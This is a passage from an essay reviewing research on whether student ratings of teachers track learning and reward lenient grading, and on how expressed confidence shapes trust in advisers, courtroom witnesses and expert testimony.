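Herbert Marsh, whose reanalysis of the Dr. Fox data had narrowed that effect, wrote in 2007 that multisection studies support the validity of SETs perhaps more than any other research. He relied on Cohen's review and a later one by Kenneth Feldman, which used the same studies and has the same problem with small samples. Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri also defended SETs in 2012 by combining earlier meta-analyses, but combining them can't remove a bias they share.

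*Do course evaluations truly reflect student learning?* (Beleche, Fairris and Marks, 2012) offers stronger support. It studied a course in which all students took the same high-stakes final test, which was marked centrally so that teachers could not be generous to their own classes. The researchers also had students' scores on a test taken before the course and other measures of their earlier skills. Students who had learned more gave higher ratings, a link the researchers describe as small but robust. Across the 82 sections, the correlation was 0.21, which means that the higher-rated of two sections would do better about 57% of the time.

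Multisection research suggests that the correlation between student ratings of teachers and scores on the current course's exam is probably above zero but no higher than 0.2. A correlation that small is not much help to a dean comparing two lecturers.

### Random assignment at the Air Force Academy

*Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction* (Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto, 2007) instead measured learning by students' grades in later courses. But the students chose their own teachers, so the best students may have gone to the best teachers. The United States Air Force Academy avoids this problem because its registrar randomly assigns students to teachers in about 30 compulsory courses.

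Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the Academy's records on 10,534 students and 421 teachers. They compared student ratings with learning only for teachers of introductory calculus, where grading was most tightly controlled. These teachers all gave the same exam and split the marking so that one teacher marked a given question for every student. They could not set their own quizzes. All students, including those planning to major in the humanities, then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses, again with randomly assigned teachers. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each calculus teacher had raised or lowered students' results in calculus and in the later courses.

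Students of higher-rated teachers tended to do better in calculus but worse afterwards. Ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with a teacher's effect on calculus results and −0.31 with the effect on later results. The teacher who ranked last for later results was sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results.

Higher ratings therefore predict better results in calculus but worse results later. A dean who picked the higher-rated of two calculus teachers would get the one whose students do better in calculus about 62% of the time, but the one whose students do better later only about 40% of the time.

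Senior professors improved students' calculus results less than junior lecturers did, but improved their later results more. Carrell and West speculate that less experienced teachers may have kept closely to the material on the exam, which every teacher saw in advance, while experienced ones taught calculus more broadly. Students may also have picked up better or worse study habits depending on their teacher.

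It is less certain that teachers who raise students' calculus results lower their results in later courses. The rank correlation between the two estimated effects was −0.68, but the variances and covariance in Carrell and West's main model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that a teacher's effect on the current exam does little to predict the effect on later courses.

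The differences between teachers were also small. A calculus teacher one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect on later courses was about the same size. This helps to explain the low correlations in multisection studies. An average section at the Academy has 20 students, so chance differences between sections give their averages a standard deviation of about 0.22. Even a perfect measure of these teachers' effects would therefore correlate with single-section averages at only about 0.23. Controlling for ability removes some of the noise, and teachers at other universities may differ more. Still, the link between ratings and a teacher's actual effect on exam scores may be considerably stronger than a multisection correlation of 0.1 or 0.2.

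### The same pattern at an Italian university

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern among students more typical than Air Force cadets. They followed 1,206 students of management, economics and law who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The university randomly assigned the students to a class for each compulsory course, and all classes in a course followed the same syllabus and took the same exam. The researchers measured a teacher's effectiveness by how well that teacher's students did in their other compulsory courses, from the same term onwards.

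On average, students of the most effective teacher in a course later scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than students of the least effective one. But teachers who were one standard deviation more effective were rated about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. By contrast, teachers whose students did well on the exam for the current course got higher ratings.

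At Bocconi, teachers usually marked their own students' exams, so high grades in the current course may partly reflect lenient marking, which can raise ratings by itself. Lenient marking is less likely to explain the negative result for later courses, because that result combines marks from many teachers.

Braga and colleagues also compared the ratings with the weather on the day students completed them. Ratings were higher on warm days and lower on rainy ones. They were also higher on foggy days, which is harder to explain by good moods. Students answered before that day's lecture, and the questions covered the whole course, so the weather must have affected their answers directly rather than through the teacher's performance that day. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect how students feel at the time, though it doesn't explain why more effective teachers got lower ratings.

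### Why students might mark down effective teachers

Braga and colleagues explain the negative link with a simple model of a student who wants good grades and dislikes work:

grade = m·h(w) + (1 − m)·x

satisfaction = grade − w²/(2A)

Here m is the share of real teaching in the course, and the rest is drilling for the exam. The student's work is w, and h(w) is the grade it earns under real teaching. Under drilling, every student gets the same grade, x, without working. A is the student's ability, and more able students find work easier. Each student chooses the amount of work that gives them the most satisfaction, then rates the teacher by how satisfied they are.

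In the model, when a teacher replaces a little drilling with real teaching, able students are more satisfied because they work hard and gain more from that work than they would have from drilling. They therefore prefer the demanding teacher. Weaker students prefer to be drilled because they lose by the change.

If this is right, the negative link should be weaker in classes with many able students. In the 25% of classes with the most high scorers on the entrance test, the link was about a quarter as strong as in the full sample. However, the model leaves out any wish to learn for its own sake, and other theories could make the same prediction. For example, able students may recognise good teaching more easily.

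Students may also misjudge how much they have learned, rather than knowingly preferring an easy course. The Harvard physics experiment described earlier isolates the effect of hard work better than most studies of teaching methods. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) gave 149 students the same slides, handouts and worked solutions in the active class and the lecture. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the teacher showed the solution, while in the lecture the teacher solved it for them as fluently as possible.

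Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a 12-question test after the active class than after the lecture, but they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the lecture's teaching higher, and more of them wanted all their physics classes taught that way. The person who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials, so neither class could have practised the test questions.

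The ratings clearly favoured the less effective method, but each student compared only two class meetings, late in a course that consisted mostly of lectures. The teachers also did not explain why the harder method might help. Students might have judged the harder method more accurately with more time or a better introduction to it.

Other studies give mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) describes a randomised study in which 39 students attended one of two versions of a statistics workshop. Those who had run an experiment and analysed their own data knew more and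 felt more confident, but they did not rate the workshop higher. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial in which students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better judges of their own learning. Students therefore don't always mark down demanding teaching, and those with more experience may be less likely to.

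### Which measure of learning to use

None of these studies measured how charming or fluent the teachers were. The ratings' low validity could mean that students rewarded delivery, as they did in the Dr. Fox experiments, but students could equally have been rewarding easy work, high expected grades or good preparation for the exam. Exam preparation is not really a matter of style, and a student with a scholarship to keep might reasonably care about it.

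The exam at the end of the course is the most convenient measure of what students learn, but the results from the Air Force Academy show how it can mislead. Teachers who know what is on the exam can raise scores by practising those questions instead of teaching what students will need later. Nearly all multisection studies use such an exam, so a positive correlation between ratings and scores may show only that students like teachers who prepare them well for it. A correlation of zero does not rule out a negative correlation between ratings and longer-term learning.

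Results in later courses are harder to inflate in this way, and for a course that prepares students for others, they are closer to what the university wants. But they also depend on how students react to their earlier teachers. A student who learned little from a bad teacher may work harder the next year to catch up, which would make the bad teacher look effective. Braga and colleagues tested for this by controlling for students' grades in all their previous courses, and their estimates of teachers' effectiveness hardly changed. That makes this less likely to be a serious problem, but doesn't rule it out, since a student can be badly taught and still get a good grade.

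Later grades also leave out much of what a good teacher can do, such as getting students to enjoy mathematics or to remember it ten years later. For many courses, there are no later grades to use. A history student may take only one statistics course, so the exam for that course may be the best available measure. Carrell and West point to a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to make such exams harder to coach for by using entirely new questions every time.

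## Lenient grading as a way to raise teaching ratings

Nearly every student wants good grades, so a teacher who marks generously might get better ratings without teaching any better. Generous marking is not strictly a style cue, because it is not a matter of presentation, but it is a good test of whether people being judged can exploit their raters.

Courses with higher grades tend to get higher ratings. Marsh and Roche (1997) put the correlation between a class's average expected grade and its average rating at about 0.20, and no higher than 0.30. Students may be rewarding lenient grading with higher ratings. Alternatively, students may learn more from good teachers, earn better grades and rightly rate those teachers highly. Or students who already liked the subject may work harder, get better grades and enjoy the course more, whoever teaches it. Only in the first case could a teacher get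 better ratings just by grading more generously.

### Five theories and four patterns

Greenwald and Gillmore, in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings* (1997), looked for patterns that would distinguish these explanations. They split the student-motivation explanation in two, since a student may be motivated to study in general or only for one course. They also added the theory that students take credit for good grades and blame the teacher for bad ones. This would make grades affect ratings even if no student meant to reward leniency.

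Their data came from courses at the University of Washington, at least 200 in each of several terms, whose teachers had volunteered to use a new questionnaire. They found four patterns:

- Within a class, students who expected better grades gave higher ratings, although they all had the same teacher.
- Ratings depended more on how the expected grade compared with the student's usual grades than on the grade itself.
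- Within a class, students who expected better grades also gave higher ratings to the teacher's handwriting, the audibility of the teacher's voice and the classroom equipment.
- Students reported doing less work in courses where they expected higher grades.

The table shows which patterns each theory predicts, according to Greenwald and Gillmore.

| Theory | Link within classes | Usual grade matters | Handwriting, voice and equipment | Less work for higher grades |
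| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good teaching raises grades and ratings | No | No | No | No |
| Some students are keener in general | Yes | No | No | No |
| Some students are keener on this course | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Students take credit for good grades and blame teachers for bad ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Students reward lenient grading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The handwriting result is hard to explain by good teaching and looks like a halo effect. Greenwald and Gillmore acknowledge that seating could also explain it, since students in the front rows tend to get better grades and can see and hear better. They say seating would not explain the ratings of the equipment, though a projector may also look better from the front.

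Only the workload pattern favours the leniency theory over the theory about credit and blame, and that pattern could also arise because some subjects combine heavy work with low grades. More than one of the theories could be true at once, so the patterns show that good teaching can't be the whole explanation, but they don't rule out that it contributes.

### Correcting ratings for grades

Greenwald and Gillmore estimated that raising grades by one standard deviation could raise a teacher's ratings by as much as 0.5 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a teacher who went from grading one standard deviation below the university's average to one above it would rise from the 31st percentile of ratings to the 69th. If the effect were only 0.2, the same change would move the teacher from about the 42nd percentile to the 58th.

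They proposed keeping student ratings but removing the part that grading and class size predict. For grades alone, such a correction has the form

corrected rating = R − k(G − average G)

where R is the course's rating, G is its average expected grade and k is the estimated effect of grades on ratings. When they applied a correction for both grades and class size to 254 courses, about 10% of the courses moved up or down by more than three tenths of the ranking. Some courses near the middle moved to the top or bottom tenth.

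The correction can be unfair, because some high grades are deserved. If k is 0.5 and good teaching helps students learn enough to earn grades one standard deviation above average, the correction lowers the teacher's rating by half a standard deviation. A k that is too high also rewards harsh marking. If the true effect of grades on ratings is only 0.2, a teacher who lowers grades by one standard deviation loses 0.2 in the raw rating but gains 0.5 from the correction. Greenwald and Gillmore accepted that their adjustment might not be the best one. To choose k well, a university would need to know how much of the correlation between grades and ratings is causal.

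### Marsh and Roche's objections

Marsh and Roche objected that leniency is a characteristic of the teacher, so differences between students in the same class are irrelevant to it. Greenwald and Gillmore replied that the theories make different predictions about those differences. Both points seem right to me, but a halo effect from a student's own grade does not establish how much a teacher's ratings would rise if the teacher raised everyone's grades.

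Marsh and Roche also pointed out that a high expected grade is a poor measure of leniency. When Marsh asked teachers how leniently they graded, their answers had little relation to most of their ratings, and in another study self-described easy graders got slightly lower ratings overall. But teachers may not know how their marking compares with their colleagues'. Studies that ask students instead tend to find that teachers seen as lenient get higher ratings. *Grading leniency, grade discrepancy, and student ratings of instruction* reports this pattern for 11 of 12 aspects of teaching among 754 students. However, students may see a teacher as lenient because they like that teacher.

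Several researchers had tried to settle the question by manipulating grades in real classes. Marsh and Roche considered six of these experiments badly flawed, partly because some of the researchers gave students false or random grades. Students who receive an absurd grade may be angry that it is unfair rather than that it is strict. Marsh and Roche also said the effects were weak, with significant differences on 5 of 19 questions in one experiment and 2 of 10 in another. Both proportions are still higher than the one in 20 expected by chance, although answers to different questions are not independent.

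In a 1980 laboratory study by Abrami and colleagues, students watched a recorded lecture, took a test and returned two weeks later to receive a grade on a generous or strict scale. They then watched and rated a second lecture. The grading scale had only weak and inconsistent effects on the ratings. A laboratory allows more control than a real course, but a grade there probably matters less to students than one on their transcript.

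Another of their arguments has weakened since 1997. They argued that learning could explain most of the link between grades and ratings, because ratings correlated no more strongly with grades than with exam results in multisection studies. But they relied on early, inflated estimates of the correlation with exam results. If learning correlates at 0.2 with ratings and at, say, 0.5 with average grades, it accounts for a correlation of only about 0.1 between grades and ratings.

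Marsh and Roche (2000), in *Effects of Grading Leniency and Low Workload on Students' Evaluations of Teaching*, found that students' perceived learning and prior interest explained much of the link between grades and ratings. But controlling for perceived learning may remove part of the effect of grades, because students may take a good grade as a sign that they learned a lot and rate the teaching higher as a result.

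Their evidence on workload is more persuasive. Courses with more work got slightly higher ratings, so students do not seem to rate courses lower for hard work in general. This is compatible with Greenwald and Gillmore's finding that courses with more work had lower grades, since students may like a demanding course and still dislike a low grade.

### What happened when Wellesley capped grades

Better evidence on whether lenient grading raises ratings comes from Wellesley College, a small private women's college. From autumn 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, or B+. Most science departments and economics already graded below that level, so the cap mainly affected the humanities and the other social sciences. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana,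 2014) compares how grades and ratings changed in the two groups of departments.

Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points, or a sixth of a letter grade, relative to the unaffected ones. Their teachers' ratings fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, from an average of 3.41. The share of students who strongly recommended their teacher fell by about 5 percentage points from 61%, and the share who did not recommend them rose from about 5% to just over 7%. Nearly all students submitted ratings because it gave them earlier access to their grades, so a change in who responded can't explain the result.

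This is good evidence that stricter grading lowers ratings, since teaching is unlikely to have got worse in just those departments at that time. It is not conclusive, because the two groups of departments could have changed in other ways. Enrolment in the affected courses also fell by almost a fifth, which changed the mix of students giving ratings. However, if the students who left were those who cared most about grades, the fall in ratings probably understates the effect.

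The study measured how much ratings fell when grading became stricter, which may differ from how much they rise when grading becomes more lenient. Students who expected an A may mind losing it more than others enjoy an unexpected one. Students may also have resented the policy itself. In one of the older experiments, students who got "poor" grades rated the teacher lower than those with "satisfactory" grades on 10 of 23 questions, but "good" grades made almost no difference.

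Wellesley dropped its grade cap in 2019. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, describes a similar policy at a large state university's business school. A ceiling of 2.8 on average grades in introductory courses significantly lowered ratings, while a ceiling of 3.2 in intermediate courses had a much smaller effect.

### Tenure rules and free cookies

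In *Tenure system and its impact on grading leniency*, Keng (2018) studied whether teachers grade more leniently when their jobs depend on student ratings, using a public university in Taiwan that changed its rules for assistant professors. Those appointed before autumn 2005 had no deadline for getting tenure, while those appointed later came under a new system that counted student ratings as evidence of good teaching.

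Professors under the new system graded more leniently, and their students were 15% less likely to fail. Those students did 0.32 standard deviations worse in later courses. Study time fell by 3%, but absences also fell by 10%, so it isn't clear that students made less effort overall.

Keng's results show that teachers respond to the tenure system as a whole, but don't isolate the effect of ratings. Tenure usually depends on research too, and professors rushing to publish may have less time to teach well. Failing fewer students also saves a teacher time and arguments.

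Gifts unrelated to grades can also raise students' ratings. In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) offered cookies to half of the groups taking a course session, and those groups rated the teaching higher. In an earlier study that Stroebe describes, classes that got chocolate bars before filling in their questionnaires gave an average rating of 4.07, compared with 3.85 in other classes. Someone unconnected with the teacher handed out the chocolate, so gratitude to the teacher is an unlikely explanation. A better mood seems more plausible, as with the higher ratings on warm days at Bocconi. These studies show that ratings can rise when the teaching has not changed, but not that lenient grading has the same effect.

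### From ratings to grade inflation

Stroebe combines such findings into an explanation of why American grades have risen for decades. Many students want high grades for little work, so they choose lenient courses and rate them highly. Universities use the ratings in decisions about promotion and pay, so teachers grade more leniently and ask for less work. Over time, grades rise and teaching gets worse.

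Stroebe (2016), in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, adds that teachers may make their courses easier without meaning to. A teacher with poor ratings may spend longer on difficult topics to explain them better, drop a few others to make room, and keep the change because ratings improve.

There is good evidence for some parts of this argument. Students avoid strict grading. At Wellesley, enrolment fell under stricter grading, and so did the ratings students gave their teachers. Universities also rely on ratings. In a 2010 survey of liberal arts colleges, 94% of deans used them to evaluate teaching. Some teachers admit to making courses easier, and in a small survey at one Wisconsin university, 38% said they had done so because of the introduction of student ratings.

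The claim that students reward light work is more doubtful. Stroebe relies mainly on the website RateMyProfessors, where ratings of easiness and quality correlate at about 0.6. But the site asked students whether they could get an A without much work, so its "easiness" rating mixes workload with grading. Marsh and Roche also found that students gave slightly higher ratings to courses with more work.

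The claim that student ratings caused grade inflation across the country is based mostly on timing, which fits only partly. Grades rose steeply in the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s while ratings were spreading, and began to rise again in the 1980s, when ratings had become common. The share of colleges that collected them went from 29% in 1973 to 68% in 1983. Ratings may have taken some years to affect careers, but rising tuition fees and more career-minded students are also plausible causes of the later rise. I think ratings probably contributed to grade inflation, but nobody has shown how much.

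### Harvard's limit on A grades

In October 2025 Amanda Claybaugh, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, published a report that called for grading reform. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* cites the report's finding that A's, not counting A-minuses, made up 60% of undergraduate letter grades in 2025, up from 24% in 2005. After the report, their share fell from 60.2% to 53.4%, and teachers reported that their ratings had dropped. The teachers' accounts fit the Wellesley result but are weaker evidence, because teachers who expect strict grading to lower their ratings may notice a drop they would otherwise have ignored.

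In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's from autumn 2027. According to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, teachers may give A's to up to 20% of the undergraduates in a course, plus four more students. There is no limit on A-minuses, and teachers can opt out by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In a student survey before the vote, 85% of respondents opposed the cap.

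Stuart Shieber, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, called grade inflation a collective-action problem that no teacher could fix alone. Greenwald and Gillmore's second pattern suggests why. If students compare a grade with what they usually get, a teacher who becomes stricter alone will look harsh, while one who becomes more lenient will get higher ratings only until other teachers do the same. If all teachers become stricter together, ratings may fall at first and then recover as students get used to lower grades.

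The cap will be much tighter in large courses, which could help researchers test whether strict grading lowers ratings. An instructor can still give six A's in a seminar of ten students, but only 34, or about 23%, in a lecture course of 150. If strict grading does lower ratings, they should fall most in the courses where instructors have to cut A's the most.

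## Confident witnesses, advisers and pundits

An adviser, a witness or a politician can sound more certain without changing anything else, whereas a teacher has to change the grades to gain from leniency. Listeners have some reason to trust confidence, because people who know a subject well tend to be surer of their answers. But confidence becomes a worse guide when speakers exaggerate it. Whether they get away with exaggerating depends largely on whether their listeners ever find out who was right.

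### Two advisers with the same record

Suppose two financial advisers each predict whether 24 stocks will rise or fall. They make the same predictions, and 18 of them (75%) are right. The first adviser always claims to be 75% sure, which matches that record, so the first adviser is perfectly calibrated. The second always claims to be 90% sure and is overconfident by 15 points. Both know the same amount about stocks, but a client who believes the second will expect two or three wrong predictions and get six.

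The client may still think the second, overconfident adviser is better. When both advisers are right, the second misses by 10 points and the first by 25. When both are wrong, the second misses by 90 points and the first by 75, but that happens only a quarter of the time. On average, the overconfident adviser misses by 30 points and the calibrated one by 37.5. The calibrated adviser scores better only if large misses count disproportionately more, for example if the client squares each miss before averaging.

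In each of three experiments, Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave college students a similar choice between two fictional advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Both always predicted the same direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but the overconfident adviser expressed 15 points more confidence, saying 80%, for instance, when the other said 65%.

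Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment they also tended to credit him with more correct predictions, although both advisers had the same number. Price and Stone explained this with a confidence heuristic, a tendency to treat expressed confidence as a sign of accuracy or knowledge.

These students did learn who was right, since they saw what happened to the stocks. But they had no money at stake, and they may just have preferred clear answers, as Price and Stone acknowledged. That preference alone would not explain why students miscounted the correct predictions.

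### When a confident witness makes a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues argued in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that people also pay attention to calibration. In their first experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness either was certain of his testimony or admitted that he was not. In half the versions, he also mistakenly said that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

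*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study in which students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness made one. The uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as the confident witness who made none. However, only about 12 students read each version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in verdicts.

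In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. One was sure of everything. The other was sure about the accident but less sure of what they had been doing earlier that day. Participants found the first witness more credible until they learned that both had been wrong about the earlier part of the day. The first witness then lost more credibility than the second, but accounts differ on how much more. Jarrett writes that the second witness became the more credible of the two, while Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, writes that they ended up about equally credible.

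*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008) tested whether listeners simply turn against a confident tone once anything goes wrong. It added versions in which the less confident witness was also badly calibrated, being sure of a detail that was wrong and unsure of one that was right. Whom participants believed depended on whether the witness had been sure of the right things, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

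In their other experiment, the confident witness had misidentified a passenger, but regained credibility when participants learned that the passenger had an identical twin. The participants seem to have considered whether the witness had good reason to be sure, which is more sensible than considering only whether every detail was correct.

These results support the calibration hypothesis, which is that people treat confidence as a guide to accuracy until they get evidence about the speaker, and then judge the speaker by how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Participants could use that evidence more easily than jurors usually can, because the researchers told them outright that a witness had made a mistake. In a trial, the opposing lawyer has to find the mistake and convince the jury of it.

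### When listeners have to pay to check

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how the two hypotheses might fit together. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a chance of a $100 prize for doing well. After making an estimate, participants could revise it using advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% sure of it. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

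Participants then rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Confidence raised accurate advisers' ratings from 3.67 to 4.00 but lowered inaccurate advisers' ratings from 2.84 to 2.23, as the calibration hypothesis predicts.

However, participants penalised overconfident advisers only in their ratings. An adviser's accuracy affected how far participants moved their own estimates towards the advice, but confidence made no significant difference. An overconfident adviser therefore got a worse reputation than a hesitant one who was equally wrong, but did not clearly have less influence.

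In a second experiment with 377 people, some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and others never did. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, and they could earn at most two. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
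| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When information about the adviser's accuracy was free, the gap between confident and hesitant advisers could be due to chance, but that is unlikely in the other two groups. Participants who never learned the adviser's accuracy had little to go on but confidence, so they were not foolish to follow it. Most of those who could buy the information did without it. With a hesitant adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% with a confident adviser.

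Listeners lose most by trusting a confident adviser who is wrong, and the participants bought no more information about inaccurate advisers than about accurate ones. It can still be sensible to check a hesitant adviser first, because someone who claims to be 95% sure seems less likely to need checking.

Participants who bought no information moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and 42% of the way towards a hesitant one's. Among those who bought some, the adviser's confidence made no difference. People who distrust confident advisers may also be readier to check, so this does not prove that checking made participants less responsive to confidence.

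Overconfidence therefore damages a speaker's credibility when listeners can easily see who was right, and increases the speaker's influence when checking is impossible or costs something. But Price and Stone's students could see the results for free and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that the adviser's 15-point exaggeration may have been too small to notice. In their own experiment, the overconfident adviser claimed to be about 95% sure and was wrong five times in a row, which would be hard to miss. Few professional advisers fail so obviously, so Price and Stone's stock experiment may be the better guide to how clients treat them.

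Even a long record may not be enough for listeners to correct fully for an adviser's overconfidence or underconfidence. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, illustrate this correction with two classmates who both scored 70% on a test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Anna then says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says 70%. If they misjudge themselves as before, Anna's real chance is about 60% and Emma's about 80%, so Emma is the better person to ask.

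In one experiment, 60 people watched two advisers judge where a picture was hidden 120 times and saw the correct answer each time. One adviser was well calibrated, while the other was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others. Participants then placed bets using only the advisers' conflicting advice. They did not adjust the advisers' stated confidence for over- or underconfidence, but the more confident adviser had more influence only if that adviser was also well calibrated.

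### Advisers who want to be chosen

Advisers have reason to exaggerate their confidence if clients choose among them before seeing their results. In *Competing to be certain (but wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had people guess weights from photographs and buy advice from one of several other participants. Before paying, buyers saw how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's estimate. More confident advisers sold more advice, and advisers claimed more precision as the rounds went on. Buyers avoided advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence was stronger. The escalation disappeared when there was only one adviser to buy from.

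The experiment shows that people change their behavior to win over their raters, which the pitch videos of startup founders could not show. If every adviser learns to claim near certainty, confidence stops being a useful cue, like talking time in job interviews.

Some advisers may remain overconfident even when their clients find out who was right and punish them for overconfidence. In *Strategically overconfident (to a fault)*, Van Zant (2022) found that people were more overconfident when they gave advice than when they made judgments in private, and that they remained so after the people they advised had punished them for it. They exaggerated most when others would judge their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent.

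Not all clients reward certainty. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. The results covered financial advice, sports and product performance.

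Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even when this lowered their average confidence. This is reasonable because an expert should know that some forecasts are safer than others. But an adviser can fake varied confidence as easily as certainty, so reflective clients may just be rewarding a different style. They still need to see the results to know whether the adviser was most confident about the forecasts that turned out to be correct.

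### Expert witnesses

Jurors often hear experts testify on subjects that jurors cannot judge for themselves. In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009) showed 299 psychology students a film of an expert testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. In the first version, the expert's voice quivered and he corrected himself. In the second, he spoke steadily and said he was "reasonably certain". In the third, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was "certain".

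Students rated the moderately confident expert as the most credible, ahead of the highly confident one and far ahead of the hesitant one. They may have marked the highly confident expert down for his loud and hurried manner rather than for his confidence. They thought he was about as knowledgeable as the moderate expert but less likeable and less trustworthy, and they did not see him as significantly more confident. The result is therefore not clear evidence that jurors dislike too much confidence.

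Students who found the expert more credible were also more willing to recommend a death sentence. This correlation doesn't show that changing the expert's delivery would change the sentence they recommended. Students who already favoured a death sentence may have found the expert more credible because he supported their view.

Parrott, Neal and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, used a similar hearing but varied how much the expert seemed to know. The more knowledgeable expert had better credentials, more relevant experience and a better grasp of the case. The 136 students noticed a modest difference, rating this expert's knowledge at 39.8 out of 50 and the other's at 36.0. The difference had no significant effect on whether they agreed with the expert or what sentence they favoured, and they liked the more knowledgeable expert less.

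Parrott and colleagues suggest that jurors may assume that anyone the court accepts as an expert knows enough. But their experiment varied more than knowledge, because the more knowledgeable expert was also more assertive and claimed never to have been wrong, as far as he or she knew. That boast may well explain why participants liked this expert less.

Jurors in a case like this seldom learn whether the expert's prediction was right, and an execution can make it impossible to find out. They depend on cross-examination or a second expert to expose overconfidence during the trial. The students in both experiments saw only one expert, so the results may not apply when two experts disagree.

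### An eyewitness's confidence, at first and in court

An eyewitness may grow more confident in an identification before the jury hears it. Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, hesitated over police photographs for nearly five minutes before she picked out Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy." The police then encouraged her, and by the trial in 1985 she was sure. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him out.

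By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to over 70% of them. In the cases that the law professor Brandon Garrett examined, all the mistaken witnesses were confident at trial, but most had been unsure at first. Some American courts now warn jurors against relying on eyewitness confidence at all. Wixted and Wells (2017) disagree, arguing in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that jurors should distrust confidence at trial but take a witness's first statement of confidence seriously if the police obtained it properly.

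They set out five conditions for a proper identification:

- The lineup contains only one suspect, alongside at least five people whom the police know to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the offender may not be in the lineup.
- The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect.
- The witness states a level of confidence immediately after choosing.

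The photographs that Thompson saw did not meet the first condition. They showed only suspects, so the police could not have recognised any choice she made as a mistake.

The last two conditions keep the officer's opinion from influencing the witness's confidence. In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. It also made them remember being more confident before the remark than they had been. Witnesses who said the remark hadn't affected them were influenced as much as the others, similar to the students in Nisbett and Wilson's halo experiment. Here feedback makes calibration worse, because the officer doesn't know who committed the crime either.

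Courts that distrust eyewitness confidence often cite its low correlation with accuracy. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, people watched a video of a staged crime, then tried to identify the thief and a waiter who also appeared. The correlation was 0.32 for the thief and 0.36 for the waiter. Yet witnesses who chose someone with 90–100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% of those with 0–20% confidence. The correlation describes how well confidence separates right from wrong witnesses overall, including the many who are moderately sure, but a jury needs to know how often witnesses with a particular level of confidence are right.

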